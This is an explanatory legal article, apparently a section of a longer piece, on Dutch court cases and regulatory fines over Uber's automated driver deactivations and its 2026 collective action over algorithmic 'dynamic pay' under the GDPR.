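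The court also required a company to state which factors it took into account and how much weight each had "at an aggregate level", completely enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), considers this a real duty to explain decisions. Some scholars had thought the GDPR required only a general description, given in advance, of how a system works. But a driver cannot demand the source code or the exact formula.

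The EU Court of Justice largely confirmed this approach in its *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling of February 2025. A company that invokes trade secrets can no longer decide alone which details to withhold.

### What else the drivers won, and what the court refused

In the two access cases the court also reversed much of the 2021 outcome. It granted most of the requests about Uber's upfront pricing system and its matching system, which groups passengers and drivers in batches. Ola had to explain its fraud probability score, its earnings profile and its allocation of trips. Ekker had argued that the reasoning about Ola's deductions should also apply to other automated decisions, and the court mostly agreed. The finding on pricing matters for the 2026 claim over pay, which also relies on Article 22, according to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*.

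The drivers also did better on the format of their data. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that in the Uber access case, the court held that a PDF file is not "structured, common, and machine-readable". The court reached the same conclusion about Ola. It gave Uber one month to comply or face a penalty.

TaxiPoint reported that Ekker called the judgments a major victory for the drivers and for everyone else who works through platforms. His description is fair for the drivers in the case, except the one Uber had interviewed. Other platform workers benefit less, because the court held that people have a right to an explanation only when a decision is solely automated within the meaning of Article 22.

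The dispute over that limit comes from an awkward sentence in Article 15 of the GDPR. It requires an organisation to disclose the existence of automated decision-making, mentions Article 22, and then requires information about the logic involved "at least in those cases". The judges acknowledged that the Dutch text might also cover partly automated decisions, but they chose the narrower reading because they thought the English and French versions and the European regulators' guidelines supported it.

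Metikoš objects that the English and French texts are just as ambiguous, and that the guidelines do not exclude a wider right. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority had ordered an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated. Metikoš finds the Amsterdam court's position understandable but prefers the Austrian one, because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision. For example, software may have been the reason Uber investigated the interviewed driver, but because of the interview, the driver had no right to know how the software worked.

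### The penalty ruling of October 2023

Uber responded to the appeal judgment with more information about its human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic. Three drivers went back to the Amsterdam District Court, which ruled on 5 October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply with the judgment for two of them, one from Britain and one from Portugal. It found Uber's explanation to the third sufficient, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023).

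The two drivers were entitled to €584,000 in penalty payments, and the sum would grow by €4,000 a day until Uber complied. Uber had again argued that the decisions were not automated and that it had to protect its security and trade secrets. The judge rejected these arguments and refused to cap or suspend the payments. She wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving "an insight into its business and revenue model", according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

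Ekker called Uber's refusal "highly objectionable" but expected the principle of transparency to prevail. It is unclear whether Uber appealed, settled or paid the full amount. The sum was trivial for a company of Uber's size, though an uncapped penalty grows with each day of delay. Access requests can also take years. The drivers had sued in October 2020, and three years later two of them still had no proper explanation.

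### Ekker on platforms and fraud

In the interview before the appeal hearing of May 2022, Ekker called Article 22 "a forgotten provision". He found it strange that automated decisions had led to so few lawsuits when they affect people so much, and he expected many more. The first judgments partly explain why there had been so few, because a person who knows nothing about a system can hardly describe its effects in detail to a judge.

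Ekker was also sceptical of Uber's use of the word "fraud". He said Uber used it for what was mostly risk management, including the risk of losing its licence if regulators thought it did too little for passengers' safety. A driver could even be accused of fraud after a passenger had done something wrong. In his view, the platform finds it easiest to get rid of the driver, because passengers bring in money and it can always find another driver.

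Ekker called this a cynical way to put it. The cases give it some support, since Uber's messages to three of the four drivers in the fraud case did not specify what they had done. But the cases do not prove it, because the appeal court examined how Uber had reached and explained its decisions and did not determine whether the drivers had committed fraud. Ekker did not want to ban facial recognition altogether. He said it might have acceptable uses if the company had proper measures for handling the system's mistakes.

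The interviewer asked what the cases could achieve if Uber carried on as before with everyone else. Ekker answered that court victories would make it easier for the data protection authority to act and for drivers to demand transparency in a class action. He added that data protection authorities everywhere lacked time, staff and money.

### The regulator's fine of August 2026

Four years later, on 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without adequately informing them, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It was the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion fine that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

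The case began with a French complaint, not Ekker's lawsuits, so it is weak evidence for his prediction that court victories would help regulators. The AP handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, which is also why Ekker could sue there. The French regulator helped with the investigation, which covered 2018 to 2022. The AP found that Uber had breached Article 22 and the duties in Articles 13 and 14 to tell people about automated processing, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M*.

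According to *Automated decisions*, a statement by the French regulator CNIL, the AP considered temporary blocks for suspected fraud fully automated, as well as temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings. The AP found no human involvement in the decisions it objected to, whereas the appeal court held in 2023 that three permanent deactivations for alleged fraud were automated because the human review was symbolic.

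Uber said its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions*. It also denied that a computer had ever permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings, and said it would appeal.

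## The 2026 collective action over Uber's pay algorithm

The 2023 appeal judgments gave a few drivers the right to learn how Uber set their pay, but Uber could keep setting it the same way. On 2 September 2026, Stichting WIE International, the Dutch foundation of Worker Info Exchange (WIE), filed a collective action at the Amsterdam District Court. It asks the court to stop Uber from setting pay this way and to award compensation to drivers in seven countries.

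News reports quoted Ekker as counsel, but it is unclear whether he leads the case or shares it with other lawyers. The public extract from the summons, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, does not name a lawyer. This may be because claimants should anonymise the extract under the courts' guidelines, Rechtspraak's *Aanbevelingen WAMCA*.

### From fixed rates to a lawsuit

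Uber used to pay drivers by time and distance. From 2020 it introduced "upfront pricing", which fixes the price before each trip, in the Netherlands, Britain and other European markets. In 2022 it also made its commission variable in Britain and said this would better match the supply of drivers to demand, according to *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, the Worker Info Exchange International (WIE) website where drivers can join the claim. WIE calls the result dynamic pay, because an algorithm sets the pay for each trip in real time. WIE says Uber also changed how it distributes trips. Uber used to assign them mainly by a driver's location and estimated arrival time, and now uses a more complex algorithm, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*.

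In November 2025, WIE sent Uber a formal letter before action. WIE demanded that Uber stop using the system and compensate drivers, and said it would otherwise go to court in Amsterdam, according to Litigation Finance Insider's *Innsworth funds landmark European challenge to Uber's algorithmic pay systems*. WIE had to attempt a settlement before it could sue.

WIE also needed data and supporters. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) invited its members to a workshop on collecting drivers' data across Europe. FNV, the Dutch union that had joined the SyRI case, was already taking part, according to ETUC's *Invitation : Online workshop* (2025). In early 2026, WIE and the App Drivers & Couriers Union asked British drivers for 100,000 signatures, according to TaxiPoint's *Workers group looking for 100,000 Uber driver signatures*. The target was ambitious, since ETUC estimated that potentially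 100,000 drivers in Britain were affected.

The lawsuit covers everyone who has driven at least one trip through Uber's driver app since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the United Kingdom. The court may choose a different starting date. The foundation is the only claimant, although OECD's *Uber Drivers Sue Over Harmful Algorithmic Pay System* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that over 240,000 drivers filed the suit. That number is better read as an estimate of the group's size than as a count of drivers who have signed up.

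### What WIE says Uber did wrong

WIE's main allegation is that Uber breaches Article 22 GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions with significant effects. According to the summons, Uber's system assigns each trip to a driver and sets the driver's pay for it without human involvement.

The 2023 appeal judgments help WIE because the court treated assigning rides and calculating prices as automated decisions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*. But those cases were about the right to an explanation, which people have even when an automated decision is lawful. The court in the collective action must decide whether Uber may make these automated decisions at all.

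WIE says none of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. Uber could argue that it needs automated decisions to perform its contracts with drivers. That argument is fairly convincing for assigning trips, since no team of employees could do it by hand while passengers wait. It is less convincing for dynamic pay, because Uber used fixed rates for years. But a taximeter also calculates a fare without human involvement, and few people would want to ban them. WIE's case is therefore stronger if Uber's algorithm evaluates the individual driver as well as the trip.

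WIE says that Uber offers drivers different amounts for the same trip, and that it uses profiling to predict and influence how they behave. Uber "categorically rejected" the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026). If Uber would offer any driver in the same place the same amount for the same trip, its pay would resemble a market price that moves with demand. Article 22 could still apply, since it does not require profiling, but WIE would lose much of its argument about surveillance. Trip records may show that similar trips pay differently. To find out why, the court would probably need information about the model that only Uber has.

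WIE also objects to Uber's use of drivers' personal data to train its algorithms. The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, and WIE says Uber had none and did not properly inform the drivers. In WIE International's *Participation Agreement*, the contract for drivers who join, the foundation stresses that Uber did not ask for their consent. The lack of consent alone would not make the training unlawful, because consent is only one of six possible legal bases. A company can also rely on its legitimate interests if the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh them, so the court will probably have to weigh Uber's interests against the drivers'.

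The remaining allegation is that Uber transferred drivers' data to the United States between 6 August 2021 and 27 November 2023 without the safeguards the GDPR requires. WIE has a stronger case here, because the AP fined Uber €290 million for these transfers in 2024. The AP's larger fine of August 2026 concerned deactivations and does not settle whether dynamic pay is lawful.

### What WIE wants from the court

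WIE wants the court to declare all three practices unlawful and to order Uber to stop the automated decisions and the training. It also wants Uber to be ordered to destroy the drivers' personal data that it has used for its dynamic models. This last demand may be difficult to win, since the court in the SyRI case refused a similar one as too general. Destroying trip records too early could also make it harder to calculate what Uber owes each driver.

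WIE seeks compensation for lost income and for the non-material harm of what it calls permanent surveillance at work and of drivers not knowing how their behaviour affects their pay. The EU Court of Justice has held that a breach of the GDPR is not enough for non-material compensation; the claimant must have suffered actual damage, though it need not be serious. This requirement matters most for the data transfers, which a driver may never have noticed.

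WIE also wants Uber to hand over what it gained at the drivers' expense or, failing that, its profits from the practice. This could help if the court finds that Uber broke the law but cannot establish how much pay each driver lost.

### How much drivers lost

WIE commissioned the economic consultancy Oxera to estimate the loss of income. Oxera used records of actual trips, which WIE had obtained through access requests. Its preliminary report covers only the Netherlands and Britain. The table combines the yearly figures in the summons with the hourly figures that TaxiPoint reported. The last column is calculated by spreading the losses over all drivers in the dataset and counting the income of drivers without losses as unchanged.

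| Dataset | Drivers who lost income | Their average loss per year | Their average loss per hour, in real terms | Average loss per year over all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 48% | €7,508 | €7.15 | about €3,600 |
| United Kingdom | 66.7% | £5,337 | £3.44 | about £3,560 |

The yearly losses in the summons are averages for only the drivers who lost income, so they do not describe the typical Uber driver. In the Dutch dataset, 52% of drivers lost nothing. If their losses are counted as zero, the average loss across all drivers is about €3,600 a year. It would be lower if some of them earned more under dynamic pay. For example, if each had gained €2,000 a year, the average loss would be about €2,560.

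The higher figure is still the relevant one for a driver who lost money, because another driver's gain does not compensate for that loss. But the mixed results may create a legal problem for WIE. A collective action requires similar interests among the claimants, and Uber can argue that drivers who did better under dynamic pay have no interest in ending it. The court could deal with this by dividing drivers into categories when it calculates damages.

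The sample may also be skewed, because it includes only drivers whose data WIE could obtain, and people who think Uber underpays them are probably more willing to take part. The hourly figures are adjusted for inflation, so a driver who earned the same number of euros per hour as before would count as worse off. WIE defines the damage as the difference between what drivers received and what they would have received without dynamic pay. Calculating it requires knowing whether Uber would have raised its old rates as prices rose, and how much the number of drivers and passengers would have changed anyway.

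Researchers at the University of Oxford had already worked with WIE to study dynamic pay in Britain. They compared about 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers from before and after Uber introduced it. According to ETUC, 82% of longer-serving drivers now earn less, having lost 8–16% of their income. Following the same drivers over time keeps newcomers from distorting the comparison, but it also leaves out people who started later, so Litigation Finance Insider overgeneralises when it applies the 82% to British drivers as a whole.

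ETUC also writes that Uber's commission "often exceeds 50% of fares", compared with 25% in the past. On its own website, WIE says only that Uber takes more than half of the fare "in some cases". The Oxford study supports Oxera's finding that most of the British drivers examined lost income, but the two are not fully independent, because WIE helped gather the data for both.

### Whether the court will hear the claim

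Under the WAMCA, the Dutch law on collective damages claims, the court must decide whether WIE may bring the claim before it considers this evidence.

The claimant has to enter the summons in a public register on time, or the court will refuse to hear the claim. A three-month waiting period follows, in which other organisations can bring a claim about the same events. If several do, the court appoints one of them as exclusive representative after considering whom they represent and what they have done, as Ploum's *Part 1 of class action in the Netherlands* explains. For a claim filed on 2 September 2026, the waiting period would normally end in early December. No report of a rival claim or a ruling had appeared by then.

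The court then decides preliminary questions, such as whether it has jurisdiction and which version of the law on collective actions applies, according to Legal 500's *The Netherlands Class Actions*. It also examines whether WIE meets the requirements for proper governance, enough money for the case and control of the litigation. The claim must also have a sufficiently close connection with the Netherlands. Most of the drivers probably live elsewhere, so WIE will have to rely largely on Uber running its European business from Amsterdam.

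According to Wijn & Stael's *Blog Collectieve acties* (2026), a foundation must also be representative, which depends on the group it claims to speak for and the size of the claims. This requirement delayed an earlier privacy case for years. In August 2020, The Privacy Collective, on whose board Ekker sits, sued the software companies Oracle and Salesforce, accusing them of using cookies to track millions of Dutch internet users and build advertising profiles.

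The Privacy Collective cited about 75,000 people who had clicked a button on its website to show their support. In December 2021, the Amsterdam District Court held that this was not enough, because the court could not tell whether these people belonged to the group, and the foundation had no contact details for consulting them. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the decision in June 2024. By then the parties had spent almost four years litigating whether the foundation could sue, and no court had decided whether the tracking was lawful.

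WIE is better prepared on this point. Drivers who join fill in a form with their details and receive updates by e-mail, and trade unions support WIE. Uber can still contest whether WIE has enough supporters in each of the seven countries. Drivers from anywhere in the European Economic Area can sign up on the website, but registrations from countries where the lawsuit does not cover trips, such as Spain, will not help WIE meet this requirement.

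### Who is bound and who pays

If the court allows the claim, group members who live in the Netherlands are normally bound by the result unless they opt out. Those who live abroad normally have to opt in, although the court can decide otherwise. Registration is therefore especially important for drivers in Britain and the other five countries. Drivers who sign the participation agreement authorise WIE to make that choice for them and to negotiate a settlement.

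Their signatures may also matter under the GDPR, which allows people to authorise a non-profit organisation to claim compensation for them. It also lets EU countries allow such organisations to act without authorisation, but that provision does not mention compensation. Under the WAMCA, a foundation can claim damages even for people who never signed anything. In a 2025 collective action against Amazon, the Rotterdam District Court asked the EU Court of Justice how the two laws fit together. If the GDPR requires authorisation, WIE could probably claim damages only for the drivers who have given it. This seems to be why the participation agreement contains an explicit instruction to claim compensation under the GDPR.

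Drivers pay nothing in advance. Innsworth Capital, a company that invests in lawsuits, finances the case and loses its money if WIE loses. If drivers receive compensation, Innsworth gets its costs back and a success fee of up to 25% of the compensation, or 22.5% for members of a union. WIE will seek these amounts from Uber, but if that fails, they come out of the drivers' compensation. A Dutch driver who received €7,508 for one year of lost income could then owe a fee of up to €1,877, plus a share of the costs.

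That is a lot of money for a driver to give up, but lawyers and economists cost so much that hardly anyone would sue Uber on their own over such an amount. Under a stricter term, drivers who withdraw after the filing still owe the fee and their share of the costs if the case later brings them compensation.
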